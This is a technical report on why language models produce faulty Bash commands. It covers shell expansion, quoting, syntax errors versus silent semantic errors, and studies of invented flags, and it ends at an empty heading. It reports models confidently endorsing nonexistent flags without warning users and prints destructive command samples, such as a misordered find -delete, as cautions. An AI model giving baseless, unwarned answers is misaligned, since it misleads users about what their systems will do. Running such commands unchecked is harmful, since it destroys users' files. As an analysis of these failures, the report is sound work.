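# Reliability of AI-written shell commands: syntactic and semantic errors in turning plain language into Bash

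## How Bash reads and runs a command

Language models can turn a request in plain language into a command for Bash, the usual command-line program on Linux. Researchers call the task natural-language-to-Bash translation, or NL2Bash and NL2SH for short. Bash is a shell, a program that reads typed commands and runs them, and people use it to manage files, processes and networks. Westenfelder, Hemberg and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Supported Natural Language to Bash Translation*, illustrate the task with a request to list the files in the directory `/workspace` whose last access was over an hour ago. The command for it is:

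```
find /workspace -type f -amin +60
```

Here `find` is a utility, a program that a command calls, and `/workspace` is the place to search. The rest are flags, options that change what a utility does. `-type f` limits the search to ordinary files, and `-amin +60` keeps those last accessed more than 60 minutes ago. *NL2CMD* (Fu, Teng and colleagues, 2023) likewise divides commands into utilities, flags and parameters such as directory names.

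Bash splits this line at the spaces, looks for a program called `find` and passes it the other five pieces of text. Only `find` interprets `-amin`. In many commands, Bash also rewrites the line before it runs anything, so the text a utility receives can differ a good deal from what the model wrote.

### From typed text to a running program

Take a folder with three files, `feb.log`, `jan.log` and `notes.txt`, and a variable (a name for a stored piece of text) called `opts` that holds the text `-i -h`. Someone wants every line that mentions an error in the log files, sorted, in a new file:

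```
grep $opts error *.log | sort > errors.txt
```

`grep` prints the lines of a file that match a pattern. The `-i` flag makes it ignore capitalization, and `-h` leaves filenames out of the output. The wildcard `*` stands for any run of characters. The pipe `|` feeds the output of `grep` into `sort`, and `>` sends the sorted lines to a file.

GNU's *Shell Operation*, a page of the manual that the GNU free-software project publishes for Bash, lists seven steps between the typed line and its result. Bash first reads the text, from the terminal, from a file or from a string that another program supplies through the option `-c`. It then breaks the text into words and operators. The cuts fall at metacharacters, which the Free Software Foundation's *The GNU Bash Reference Manual* (2025) defines as the space, the tab, the newline and the characters `|`, `&`, `;`, `(`, `)`, `<` and `>`. With square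 brackets to mark off the pieces, the line now looks like this:

```
[grep] [$opts] [error] [*.log] [|] [sort] [>] [errors.txt]
```

The third step is parsing. Bash groups the pieces into commands according to its grammar and finds a pipeline of two:

```
command 1:  [grep] [$opts] [error] [*.log]
command 2:  [sort] [>] [errors.txt]
```

If a line breaks the grammar, for instance by having two pipes separated only by a space, Bash rejects it at this stage and runs none of it.

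Expansion comes next. In this step Bash replaces variables, wildcards and embedded commands with their values. The order matters, and GNU's *Shell Expansions* fixes it. Braces come first, so that `{a,b}` becomes two words. Then Bash works from left to right through tildes (short for a home directory), variables, arithmetic and command substitution, in which the output of a command inside `$(...)` takes the place of the command. Word splitting follows, then the matching of filenames, and the removal of quotation marks is always last. The example has one variable, and its value goes in as a single piece:

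```
[grep] [-i -h] [error] [*.log]
```

Word splitting then cuts that piece in two. According to GNU's *Word Splitting*, Bash splits only the results of expansions outside double quotes, and it cuts at spaces, tabs and newlines unless the `IFS` variable sets other separators.

```
[grep] [-i] [-h] [error] [*.log]
```

The splitting is useful here because `grep` needs two separate flags. If the model had put double quotes around `$opts`, `grep` would have received `-i -h` as one argument and rejected it.

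Now Bash looks for wildcards and replaces each pattern with a sorted list of the filenames that match it:

```
[grep] [-i] [-h] [error] [feb.log] [jan.log]
```

GNU's *Filename Expansion* describes two rules that can mislead a reader of generated commands. By default, a wildcard at the start of a name does not match a leading dot, so `*.log` skips hidden files such as `.old.log`. If nothing matches, Bash normally leaves the pattern unchanged and runs the command with `*.log` as a literal filename.

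Redirection affects the second command. Bash opens `errors.txt` for writing and drops both `>` and the filename from the argument list, which leaves `sort` with no arguments at all:

```
[sort]    (input from grep, output to errors.txt)
```

Bash sets up redirection before it starts the utility. If the output file already exists, `>` cuts it to zero length, according to GNU, unless the user has turned on the `noclobber` option. The command `sort notes.txt > notes.txt` erases the file's contents instead of sorting them in place, because the file is already empty when `sort` opens it.

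Bash runs the utilities only after that. If a command's name has no slash, Bash looks for it first among the functions the user has defined, then among its built-in commands, and then in the directories listed in the `PATH` variable, according to GNU's *Command Search and Execution*. Bash starts `grep` with five arguments and `sort` with none, each in its own process, and waits for both to finish.

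Each command ends with an exit status, a number from 0 to 255. Zero is meant to signal success and any other value failure. GNU's *Exit Status* explains that this provides one way to report success and many ways to report what went wrong. A status of 127 means that Bash did not find the command, and 126 means that it found a file it could not execute. Most other values come from the utility, and their meaning varies. For example, `grep` returns 1 when it runs correctly but finds no matching line.

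GNU's *Pipelines* specifies that a pipeline's exit status is, by default, that of its last command. If the folder held no log files, Bash would leave `*.log` unchanged, and `grep` would try to open a file of that name, print an error message and return 2. `sort` would receive no input and return 0. The pipeline would therefore return 0 and leave an empty `errors.txt`, replacing any earlier file of that name. With the `pipefail` option on, it would return 2.

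### What Bash leaves to the utilities

Bash's grammar covers quotes, pipes, redirections and loops, but not the arguments of utilities such as `find` or `grep`. Each utility interprets its own arguments, so the same letter can mean different things. For example, `-i` makes `grep` ignore case, makes `rm` ask before each deletion, and makes `sed`, which edits streams of text, overwrite its input file. Westenfelder and colleagues point out that `awk` and `sed` each have their own small language. Bash passes a program written in either language to the utility as text, like any other argument.

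In the command that opened this section, changing `+60` to `-60` makes `find` list files accessed within the last hour, the reverse of the request. Changing `-amin` to `-mmin` instead makes it check when files were last modified. Bash parses all three versions, and `find` accepts them and returns an exit status of zero if it can read the folder. The altered versions contain semantic errors, meaning that they parse but do not do what the user asked. If a model invents a flag, such as `-accessed`, the error message comes from `find`, because Bash has no list of valid flags to check against.

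Some characters mean one thing to Bash and another to a utility, and quoting determines which program interprets them. The Linux Documentation Project's *Quoting* gives the example `grep '[Ff]irst' *.txt`. The quotes stop Bash from expanding the square brackets, so `grep` receives them intact and matches either a capital or a lowercase f. Without the quotes, the command would still work most of the time, because under GNU's rule Bash leaves the pattern unchanged if no file in the folder is called `first` or `First`. That is arguably worse than never working, which is what the guide says would happen. If the folder contains only a file called `First`, Bash replaces the pattern with that name, and `grep` misses every line that has the word only in lowercase.

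### Quotes and a filename with a space

Quoting makes Bash take text literally instead of expanding or splitting it. Single quotes protect every character between them. Double quotes protect most characters, but according to GNU, the dollar sign, the backquote and, in some positions, the backslash keep their special meaning. So does the exclamation mark where Bash uses it to recall earlier commands. Bash therefore still expands a variable inside double quotes, but does not split the result.

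The table shows the difference with a file named `my notes.txt`. The variable `file` holds that name, and the utility `cat` prints the contents of the files it receives.

| Typed command | What `cat` receives |
|---|---|
| `cat my notes.txt` | two arguments, `my` and `notes.txt` |
| `cat "my notes.txt"` | one argument, `my notes.txt` |
| `cat 'my notes.txt'` | one argument, `my notes.txt` |
| `cat $file` | two arguments, `my` and `notes.txt` |
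| `cat "$file"` | one argument, `my notes.txt` |
| `cat '$file'` | one argument, `$file` |

Either single or double quotes will protect a name typed out in full. A variable needs double quotes, because Bash treats `$file` inside single quotes as five ordinary characters. Bash removes the protecting quotes at the end of expansion, so `cat` receives neither the quotes nor any indication of whether a name came from a variable. The Bash Hackers Wiki's *Expansions and substitutions* uses a similar example to explain that the called program receives only the finished text.

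An empty variable without quotes disappears, so `cat $file` becomes `cat`, which waits for input from the keyboard. In double quotes, the variable becomes an empty argument, and `cat` reports that there is no such file. Wildcards can match filenames with spaces without needing quotes. `cat *.txt` passes `my notes.txt` as one argument because Bash matches filenames after it splits words, and Greg's Wiki, a community guide to Bash, confirms that Bash does not split the resulting names again. If the redirection target after `>` expands to more than one word, Bash reports an error.

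Double quotes also leave command substitution active. In `echo "$(rm notes.txt)"`, Bash runs `rm` during expansion and deletes the file before `echo` starts, even though the line appears only to print text. With single quotes, `echo` would print `$(rm notes.txt)` literally and the file would remain.

The usual advice, given on the Greg's Wiki page on quotes, is to put double quotes around every expansion when in doubt. Its model command for copying a file is `cp -- "$src" "$dest"`. The `--` marks the end of the flags. Without it, `cp` would treat a filename in `src` that began with a hyphen as a flag, even if the variable were quoted, because quotes don't affect what a utility does with its arguments. When a command passes through two shells, for instance on its way to another machine, the text goes through expansion and quote removal twice.

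### From the NL2Bash corpus to general language models

Fu and colleagues trace the wish to program in ordinary language to the computer scientist Jean Sammet, who wrote about it in 1966. Research on Bash relied for years on the NL2Bash corpus, which Xi Victoria Lin and colleagues published in 2018. It contains 9,305 English descriptions paired with matching commands. Freelance software engineers gathered the pairs by hand from forums, tutorials, technical blogs and course materials, at about 50 an hour before filtering. In 2020 the machine-learning conference NeurIPS hosted NLC2CMD, a competition in translating English into Bash that used this corpus as its data. The baseline, an earlier recurrent neural network called Tellina, scored 13.8%. The winning team, Magnum from Vanderbilt University, reached 53.2% with a transformer, the design behind today's language models. The scoring compared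 the utilities and flags in each command with those in a reference command known to fulfil the request. Neither command was run, so the scores don't measure how many commands worked.

The runner-up, a team called Hubris, scored 51.3% with a version of GPT-2, a general language model that OpenAI had released the year before, which the team trained further on the task. Its system took about 21 times as long as Magnum's to produce a command, and Fu and colleagues judged it too slow and too large to run all the time in the background of a terminal. By 2025, the best systems for the task were general-purpose language models that needed no training specific to Bash, according to Westenfelder and colleagues. Companies had built such models into command-line products, including Warp, GitHub's Copilot CLI and Microsoft's AI Shell.

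In tools of this kind, the model proposes a command, which runs only if a person accepts it, and the person can also edit or reject it. But someone who asked for help because `find` is hard to remember may not notice `-60` where `+60` should be. An agent is a language model that issues commands itself, without waiting for approval, then reads the results and continues. The software around it passes the model's text to Bash, often as a string through the option `-c`, and returns the output and exit status to the model, which uses them to decide what to run next. If an agent ran the log-file pipeline in a folder without log files, it would get back an exit status of zero. The only sign of a problem would be the error message from `grep`, if the software had captured it.

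## Telling a syntax error from a semantic error

A syntax error violates Bash's grammar, so Bash cannot parse the command. A command with a semantic error parses but does not do what the user asked. Many semantic errors produce an error message or a nonzero exit status. A silent error is a semantic error that produces neither, so the command appears to succeed even though its result is wrong.

Five questions, asked in this order, sort a generated command. The first one that turns up a fault decides the class.

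1. Does Bash parse the command?
2. Do the utility and its flags exist on this machine?
3. Does the command run without complaint?
4. Is the result what the user asked for?
5. Did anything else change?

A command that Bash cannot parse has a syntax error. A fault that appears at any later question is a semantic error, and it is silent if the command ran without an error message. Only the last three of the five questions require running the command, preferably on a copy of the files. If the request concerns the age of files, the copy must keep their dates, which `cp -a` does and a plain `cp -r` does not.

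### Parsing without running

Bash has an option for the first question. With `-n`, according to GNU's *The Set Builtin*, Bash reads commands without executing them. An interactive shell ignores the option, so typing `set -n` at the prompt does nothing. The manual page in Void Linux's *bash* adds that the single-letter options of `set` also work when Bash starts, so the simplest method is to save the candidate in a file and start a second Bash on it:

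```
bash -n candidate.sh
```

If `bash -n` prints nothing, the file parses. Essential Books' *Checking the syntax of a script with -n* gives the example of a script with a missing quotation mark, for which Bash reports that it reached the end of the file while looking for the match to a quote on line 128.

`bash -n` checks only whether Bash can parse a command. It accepts `fnid /srv/logs -naem x` because any word can be a program name or an argument. `type find` shows whether Bash can find the `find` utility, and the utility's manual page on the same machine lists its flags.

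### One request and ten commands

Take the request "delete the log files older than 30 days in `/srv/logs`". The user is working in their home folder, which Bash abbreviates to `~`, and has permission to delete any of these files:

```
/srv/logs/old.log      last modified 45 days ago
/srv/logs/edge.log     30 days and 12 hours ago
/srv/logs/new.log      2 days ago
/srv/logs/old.txt      45 days ago
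~/install.log          100 days ago
```

Suppose "log files" means ordinary files with names ending in `.log`, and "older than 30 days" means last modified more than 30 days ago, counting only full days. Then the command should delete `old.log` and leave the other four files alone. The table lists ten candidate commands and what each does with GNU `find`, the usual version on Linux.

| Command | What happens | Where it fails | Class |
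|---|---|---|---|
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | deletes `old.log` | nowhere | correct |
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log -mtime +30 -delete` | Bash rejects the line | parsing | syntax error |
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -older 30 -delete` | `find` rejects `-older` | flags | visible semantic error |
| `find /srv/log -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | `find` reports that the folder does not exist | running | visible semantic error |
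| `find -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete` | deletes `~/install.log` | result | silent error |
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name '*.log' -mtime 30 -delete` | deletes `edge.log` | result | silent error |
| `find /srv/logs -type f -name *.log -mtime +30 -delete` | deletes nothing | result | silent error |
| `find /srv/logs -name '*.log' -o -name '*.LOG' -mtime +30 -delete` | deletes nothing | result | silent error |
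| `find /srv/logs -delete -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30` | deletes all four files and the folder | other changes | silent error |
| `find /srv/logs -type f -mtime +30 -delete` | deletes `old.log` and `old.txt` | other changes | silent error |

Bash itself rejects only the command with the missing quote. At an interactive prompt this may not look like a rejection, because Bash shows a `>` and waits for the closing quote. If the model misplaces the quote instead of omitting it, as in `-name '*.log -mtime +30' -delete`, the line parses. `find` then looks for names that end in `.log -mtime +30`, finds none and exits with status zero.

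`find` rejects the invented flag with the error `invalid predicate`, which the GNU manual lists as the message for an unknown test (GNU, 2024). `find` reads all of its arguments before it starts to search, so it stops before the `-delete` at the end can take effect.

A `find` command can fail in two ways when the model gets the folder wrong. If the folder does not exist, `find` prints an error and returns a nonzero status. The Linux manual page *find(1)* advises against relying on the results when the status is nonzero. If the model leaves the folder out, GNU `find` searches the current folder. In the example, it deletes an unrelated file in the user's home folder.

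`find` divides a file's age by 24 hours and drops the remainder, which gives 45 for `old.log`, 30 for `edge.log` and 2 for `new.log`. `-mtime +30` means greater than 30, so it matches only `old.log`. `-mtime 30` means exactly 30, so it matches files between 30 and 31 days old, which here is only `edge.log`. The two commands therefore delete different files. In a job that runs every day, the faulty version, `-mtime 30`, would look right for a while because it would delete each newer file when it reached 30 days old, but it would leave the backlog of older files in place.

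The unquoted wildcard is the least predictable of the ten. As with the unquoted `[Ff]irst` in the earlier `grep` example, its effect depends on the files in the current folder:

- If the current folder has no matching file, Bash leaves the pattern as it is, and the command works.
- If it has one, as in the example, `find` receives `-name install.log` and searches `/srv/logs` for a file of that name.
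- If it has two or more, `find` receives an extra argument and stops with the message `paths must precede expression`.

So the same line can be correct, silently wrong or visibly wrong. ShellCheck is a program that reads shell code without running it and warns of likely errors. Its page on this mistake, *SC2061*, notes that the replacement may happen "today or suddenly in the future".

The other faults come from the order in which `find` evaluates its arguments. In Oils' *find and test* (2021), the developer of a newer shell agrees with a reader who calls these arguments "a tiny filter language" with its own rules of order and precedence. Where no operator stands between two tests, `find` assumes "and", which binds more tightly than `-o`, meaning "or". The command with `*.LOG`, presumably an attempt to catch names in capitals as well, therefore amounts to this:

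```
(name ends in .log)  or  (name ends in .LOG and older than 30 days and delete)
```

For `old.log` the left side is already true, so `find` never reaches the deletion.

If `-delete` comes first, `find` deletes each file before checking its type, name and age. GNU warns that this order makes `find` try to delete everything below the starting point. In early 2022, a user called admin4 (2022) reported on the package's mailing list that running `find . -delete -name "*f25020672.avi*"` had deleted everything in the folder, and bet that 90% of people would expect the command to delete only the files with that name. James Youngman (2022), one of the two maintainers, replied that `find` could in theory warn that the name test had no effect, but that the files would still have been deleted. The user then posted `find . -name *.doc -delete` as an example of the right order. Bernhard Voelker (2022),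 the other maintainer, said this was also a bad example, because the pattern lacked quotes and the command lacked `-type f`.

The last command in the table has no name test, so it deletes `old.txt` along with `old.log`. Commands that fail only at the last question do everything the user asked. Each of them removes `old.log`, and someone who checks only for that will be satisfied. Westenfelder and colleagues found a stranger case when they asked a small Llama model to remove all empty folders below a given one. The model wrote a correct `find` command but followed it with `rm -f /dev/null`. Linux programs send unwanted output to `/dev/null`, and removing it corrupted the test system. *QuoteBench* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a set of 56 tests of Bash commands, includes the last question in its scoring, so a command that produces the right file but leaves a stray one beside it fails.

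Most of the ten examples are silent errors because they were chosen to illustrate them, so the table doesn't show how often such errors occur. Silent errors are common, though. Li and colleagues found that 23.4% to 47.0% of failing runs returned an exit status of zero.

### Cases near the line

In this command, the model has forgotten the closing brace of an `awk` program that prints the first word of each line:

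```
awk '{print $1' access.log
```

Bash treats the text between the single quotes as one argument, so `bash -n` accepts the line. When the command runs, `awk` reports a syntax error and executes nothing. Since this report defines a syntax error by Bash's grammar, the mistake counts here as a visible semantic error. A single character can change which kind of error a mistake is. GNU's manual lists `find . -print \)` as a typical cause of the message `unexpected extra predicate`, which comes from `find`. Without the backslash, Bash would treat the stray bracket as part of its own grammar and reject the whole line.

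The wording of an error message is therefore a poor guide to whether an error is syntactic or semantic. The command `echo $((5 +))` contains an unfinished sum, but `bash -n` accepts it because Bash reads the sum, and reports the error, only during expansion. Bash's documentation calls this "a syntax error in an arithmetic expansion", but by the time the error appears, Bash has parsed the command and may have run others before it, so it counts as a visible semantic error.

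Models sometimes wrap a command in explanation, which Westenfelder and colleagues count as a separate failure, incorrect output format. Suppose the software passes the whole reply to Bash, and the reply begins with the line "Here is the command:". That line is valid Bash. Bash looks for a program called `Here`, reports that it does not exist, then runs the next line, which does the deletion. The exit status is zero because it comes from the last command. If the model had written "Here's the command:" above the correct command in the table, the apostrophe would have left an odd number of single quotes and Bash would have run nothing.

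Whether a flag exists depends on the machine. The `find` on macOS comes from BSD, a separate branch of Unix. GNU's `find` needs `-regextype posix-extended` to search with extended regular expressions, a more flexible kind of pattern, while the BSD manual page man.bsd.lv's *find* gives `-E`. Each system rejects the other's flag. Other flags exist on both systems but behave differently. `-depth 2` selects files two levels down in the BSD version that CheriBSD documents, but GNU's `-depth` takes no number and only changes the order of the search. BSD's `find` can also be safer because it is stricter about requiring a folder. The command in the table that leaves the folder out would cause a visible error on a Mac but causes a silent one on Linux.

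The correct command in the table may not work on every system. *Bash bits find has a delete option*, a post on a system administrator's site, points out that POSIX, the common standard for Unix-like systems, does not specify `-delete`, so some embedded systems may lack it. The older form ends in `-exec rm {} \;`, which runs `rm` on each match. That form would have worked in the Unix of 1979, according to GNU's *Deleting Files*.

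Parsing depends on the machine too, though less often. `rm !(*.log)`, which deletes every file except the logs, is valid only if Bash's `extglob` option is on. Many Linux systems turn it on for people at a terminal, but it is off by default when a program starts Bash with `-c`. A command that works when a person types it can therefore be a syntax error when an agent runs it. Commands should be judged against the system and settings on which they will run.

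Whether a warning appears can also depend on how the command is run. A test such as `-name 'app/*.log'` can never match, because the pattern is compared only with the last part of a path. GNU's `find` warns about this, but by default only if its input comes from a terminal, and the warning does not change the exit status. An agent that runs the command without a terminal therefore gets empty output and an exit status of zero, without the warning a person at a keyboard would see.

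An error message or nonzero exit status also doesn't always mean that the command is wrong. For example, `grep` returns 1 when nothing matches. If the user mistakenly asked for `/srv/log` when the folder is called `/srv/logs`, a command that translates the request faithfully can still produce an error. When checking test data, Westenfelder and colleagues sort faults into invalid prompts, invalid commands and invalid environments, such as a missing file or utility that stops a valid command from working. An error at the third question is a reason to find out which of these caused it.

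### Requests with two readings

The fourth question assumes that the request has one meaning. "Delete the log files older than 30 days" has several that a reasonable person could intend, and the correct command in the table has picked one of each:

- *Thirty days.* `edge.log` is 30 days and 12 hours old, which most people would call older than 30 days. `-mtime +30` keeps it, because `find` drops the half day. `-mtime +29` would delete it. GNU's own manual uses `-mtime +90` for files not modified "in over 90 days", so the convention in the table is the usual one, but it is a convention.
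- *Older.* `-mtime` measures the time since the last modification. A log that a program opened a year ago and wrote to this morning is new by that measure and old by its date of creation. Some systems do not record the date of creation at all.
- *In the folder.* `find` searches subfolders as well. With `-maxdepth 1` it would stay at the top level.
- *Log files.* The pattern `'*.log'` leaves out compressed logs such as `app.log.gz`. It includes hidden files such as `.old.log`, which Bash would skip if it expanded the same pattern itself.

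A command that follows any of these readings is not a semantic error just because the user meant another. A command is a semantic error if what it did fits no sensible reading of the request, or if the user had already made clear which reading they meant. Westenfelder and colleagues similarly accept both `du -s .` and `du -d 0 -h` for the request "Print the disk usage of the current directory", although the first prints a plain number and the second a rounded figure with a unit.

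When a request is ambiguous, the narrower reading is the better default for a command that deletes files, because a second command can delete any that the first one missed. The choice hardly matters for a command that only lists files, since the user can look at the output and ask again.

### Scripts that fail after they have started

A syntax error in a single line is harmless in one respect, because Bash runs none of the line. That is not true of a script. Bash reads a script piece by piece and runs each complete command before it parses the next, so it may reach a syntax error only after doing a good deal of work. This script lacks the `fi` that should close its `if`:

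```
cd /srv/logs || exit 1
find . -type f -name '*.log' -mtime +30 -delete
if [ -e old.txt ]; then
  echo "old.txt is still there"
```

Bash changes to the folder, deletes `old.log`, begins to read the `if`, reaches the end of the file and reports a syntax error. It exits with a nonzero status, but the file has already been deleted. The result is the same if the four lines are passed as one string through `-c`, as many agents would pass them. In the script that Essential Books tested, which had an unmatched quote on line 128, an ordinary run would have executed any complete commands above that line before Bash detected the error.

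`bash -n` avoids this because it parses the whole file without running anything. Putting the whole script between `{` and `}` also works, because Bash treats everything inside the braces as one command and has to parse all of it before running any of it.

An agent may do damage when it corrects a syntax error if it doesn't realize that Bash has already run part of the script. If it adds a missing `fi` and sends the whole script again, every command above the unclosed `if` runs twice. This does no harm if the command deletes old logs, but it may if the command adds a line to a configuration file.

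### Where other authors draw the line

Researchers distinguish syntactic from semantic errors in different ways, partly because they work on different languages. In *SemOPT*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study models that write code for solvers, programs that find the best solution to a planning problem. They call an error syntactic if the code fails to run or the solver finds the problem infeasible, and semantic if the code returns an answer to the wrong problem. By this definition, nearly every visible failure is syntactic. *TAHOE* (2026) uses a similar rule for the database language SQL. A syntax error is anything the database engine rejects, including a function name from another SQL dialect, and a semantic error is a query that runs but returns the wrong data.

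This division is practical because a visible failure comes with an error message that the model can use. When Zhou and colleagues had a model review and revise its own code for three rounds, it corrected 66.7% of the errors they call syntactic and 21.4% of those they call semantic.

*Programming Language Techniques for Bridging LLM Code Generation Semantic Gaps* (Du, Wang and Wang, 2025) draws the line between syntax and semantic errors much earlier, counting wrong parameters and undefined names as semantic errors even though they usually stop a program with a message. It also cites a scheme with four levels: syntax, execution, functional correctness and code quality. For Bash, *BashCoder-R1* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) likewise scores parsing, ShellCheck warnings and functional correctness separately.

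*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) covers formal descriptions of logic, planning and constraint problems. It classes failures to parse or execute as "non-runnable wrong" and silent semantic failures as "runnable wrong". Among the first-attempt failures of commercially hosted models, all were runnable in the planning tasks and 39.1% were runnable in the constraint problems.

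This report divides errors into syntax errors, visible semantic errors and silent errors. Syntax errors are those Bash's parser rejects. They form a separate category because `bash -n` can detect them without running anything, and because a single line that fails to parse has not touched any files. An invented flag also produces an error message, but the line parses, so Bash starts to run it. For example, `find /srv/logs -older 30 > list.txt` empties `list.txt` before failing, because Bash sets up the redirection before `find` starts. Zhou and colleagues and *TAHOE* focus on the distinction between visible and silent errors, which matters because an agent can react to an error message but gets no such signal from a silent error.

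The choice of boundary between syntax and semantic errors greatly affects published percentages. Suppose a model writes 100 faulty commands, of which 10 have unmatched quotes, 40 have invented flags and 50 run but do the wrong thing. Under the rule in *TAHOE*, 50% of the errors are syntax errors because invented flags are included, compared with 10% under Bash's grammar.

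## Why models write commands that parse but do the wrong thing

A language model writes a command one token (a word or part of a word) at a time by estimating what is likely to come next. *CAI Fluency* (2025), a guide to AI tools for security work, attributes code that is syntactically right but semantically flawed to this method, because the model learns from examples rather than from a language's formal rules. This explanation fits Bash well, though the guide does not test it. Every command in the training text illustrates Bash's grammar, but far fewer come with a record of which files they changed, so a model probably sees much more evidence of Bash's syntax than of what commands do.

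### The wrong utility

Suppose the request is to make a backup of `report.txt` called `backup.txt`.

```
ln report.txt backup.txt     # wrong
cp report.txt backup.txt     # right
```

`cp` creates a second file, while `ln` gives the existing file a second name. Both commands return zero, and immediately afterwards the original and new names lead to the same text in either case. If a command such as `echo draft >> report.txt` then writes to the original, a supposed backup made with `ln` changes too.

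*Local LLMs for NL2Bash* (Jacobs, Lapon and Naessens, 2026) tested 22 models small enough to run on a single graphics card and found models using `ln` where the task needed `cp`. The prompt was part of the cause. The test software had added worked examples to it, and when these had little to do with the task, models sometimes took the wrong utility from them.

A model does not normally go back and change a word it has written, so a wrong first word affects everything after it. If it wrongly starts with `ln`, it will most likely continue with arguments that suit `ln`. Westenfelder and colleagues examined the probability that Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small model Meta released in 2024, gave to each token of the correct commands in their test set. The first token, which in their data was the utility, had an average relative probability about 10,000 times lower than that of the tokens after it.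 They concluded that the model was unlikely to start with the right utility, but that if it did, the right flags and arguments were very likely to follow.

The same model got 46% of the test tasks right without help, so that finding can't mean that it nearly always picks the wrong utility. Format may explain part of the gap. The models often began with an explanation or code-block markers despite an instruction not to, and any probability given to such an opening lowers the probability of the utility. The high figure for the later tokens is also weak evidence that the model is sure of each one, because it can copy many of them, such as a folder's name, straight from the request, and one doubtful `+` would barely change the average over a whole command.

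In another test, by contrast, the same model often chose the right tool but was marked wrong on the rest of the command. *KaliBench* (Li, Suryanto and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 configurations of openly available models on 5,000 requests for tools on Kali Linux, a version of Linux for security work. Llama-3.1-8B chose the right tool for 61.7% of the requests but wrote exactly the right command for only 12.5%, so when it had the right tool, it got the rest exactly right about one time in five. KaliBench is harsher than the test by Westenfelder and colleagues, since it includes many obscure tools and compares each command with a single answer, allowing only for flags in a different order or under an alternative name.

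The case for applying the first-word finding to other models is even weaker. In tests by Westenfelder and colleagues, forcing the first word to be a utility helped the Llama models but badly hurt the Qwen models. Many newer models also write out their reasoning before the command, so their first word is no longer the utility.

Westenfelder and colleagues sort the failures they saw in Llama, Qwen and GPT models into three types:

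- *Incorrect output format*: the reply contains an explanation or formatting as well as the command.
- *Incorrect utility*: the utility cannot do what the request describes.
- *Syntactically incorrect command*: the reply is not valid Bash.

Researchers found that format was the main problem in models with fewer than 7 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. Their list of error types has no category for the right utility with the wrong flag, such as `-mtime 30` when the request needs `-mtime +30`. In KaliBench, most errors were in flags and arguments.

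### The wrong flag or the wrong order

One character can reverse what a command does. Here the request is to stop everyone but the owner from changing `plan.txt`.

```
chmod go+w plan.txt     # wrong
chmod go-w plan.txt     # right
```

`chmod` changes permissions, `g` and `o` stand for the file's group and all other users, and `w` is permission to write. The plus sign grants the permission that the user wanted to remove. The two lines differ in only one of their 19 characters, and both presumably occur often in training text. A wrong utility often makes the rest of a line look odd, but a wrong sign does not, because a filename follows either way. To choose the right sign, the model can rely only on the link between "stop" and the minus sign.

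Letters are no more dependable, because different people wrote the standard utilities over several decades. Like `-i`, the flag `-n` has several unrelated meanings:

| Command | What `-n` does |
|---|---|
| `sort -n` | sorts by numerical value |
| `head -n 5` | prints the first five lines |
| `grep -n` | adds line numbers |
| `sed -n` | prints only the lines the program asks for |
| `cp -n` | leaves existing files alone |

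Even the number of dashes before a flag varies between commands. *The Command Line GUIde* (2025) describes a program that builds menus for commands and relies on each command's grammar to specify whether a flag takes one dash, two or none.

The same option can mean different things in different utilities, so a command can run without an error and still do the wrong thing. `-r` makes `rm`, `cp` and `grep` work through subfolders. If someone asks for a list of everything in a folder and its subfolders, a model that applies this pattern to `ls` will write `ls -r`, which lists only the top level, in reverse order. The right command is `ls -R`.

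The order of arguments causes similar trouble. Take the request "make `latest` a link to the folder `release-5`".

```
ln -s latest release-5     # wrong
ln -s release-5 latest     # right
```

A request to create a link called `latest` to the folder `release-5` names the link first, but `ln` expects the target first. A model that keeps the English order writes `ln -s latest release-5`. Because `release-5` already exists, this command creates a link called `latest` inside it that points to itself, and returns zero, the exit code for success. Reviewers working with Li, Suryanto and colleagues found swapped input and output arguments, among other faults, in machine-written commands after two rounds of automatic checks.

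### Flags that do not exist

Models also invent flags. A user who wants the disk usage of each folder one level down might get this:

```
du -h --depth=1         # wrong
du -h --max-depth=1     # right
```

The flag `--depth=1` works with `git clone`, which copies a software project, but GNU `du` rejects it. Li, Suryanto and colleagues describe four recurring flag errors. Models mix up the long and short forms of a flag, invent a long form for a tool that has only short ones, turn a plain argument into a flag, or confuse singular and plural, as in `--symlink` for `--symlinks`. In each case the model seems to treat the tools as more regular than they are. Most invented flags produce an error message, but the singular form may still work, because many GNU utilities accept a shortened long flag if it matches only one option.

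KaliBench gives good evidence that models write the wrong command because they lack details about the tools, not because they misunderstand the request. On average, the models chose the right tool for 72.0% of requests but wrote the exact command for only 22.3%. Giving them a list of 20 candidate tools raised correct tool choices to 95.2% but exact commands only to 28.3%. When the prompt also included the tools' documentation, exact commands rose to 73.1%. *Caruca* (2025) likewise found that a model working from manual pages described the options of 116 out of 120 commands without a discrepancy.

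Models sometimes invent options even when they have the documentation. Li, Suryanto and colleagues had Qwen3-Max write their first set of commands from official documentation, and over half contained an invented or misspelled option, such as `--silent` for `--silence`. Stronger models also still get flags and arguments wrong. GPT-5.6-Sol, the best model they tested without documentation, wrote the exact command for 61.7% of the requests.

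Larger model size helps less with invented names than with other kinds of error. In *Refusing the Impossible*, Dasu, Kundu and Tan (2026) gave 17 open models impossible programming requests. When a request was impossible in theory, models with up to 7 billion parameters wrote baseless code 84% of the time, compared with 32% for models with 80 billion or more. When a request named a plausible but nonexistent item, such as a software package or a flag, the rates were 88% and 61%. Sixteen of the 17 models accepted `-Zsecure-runtime`, an invented flag for the Rust compiler. The answer from gpt-oss 120B even included the compiler version the flag supposedly needed and a table of troubleshooting tips.

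The user supplied the false name in these tests, so the figures measure how readily models accept one, not how often they invent flags unprompted. This still matters to anyone who half remembers a flag and asks for a command that uses it. Two thirds of the baseless answers carried no warning. Models gave more baseless answers to requests phrased as routine work than to casual questions, and people usually phrase requests for commands that way.

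An invented setting can be harder to notice than an invented flag. *How Good LLM-Generated Password Policies Are?* (2025) had models write the file that sets a Linux system's password rules. Some models added nonexistent settings, such as `check_userpass`, which the system ignored without reporting an error. A command that writes such a file would return zero, and the user would wrongly believe the protection was in place.

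### Rules that a model can state but does not apply

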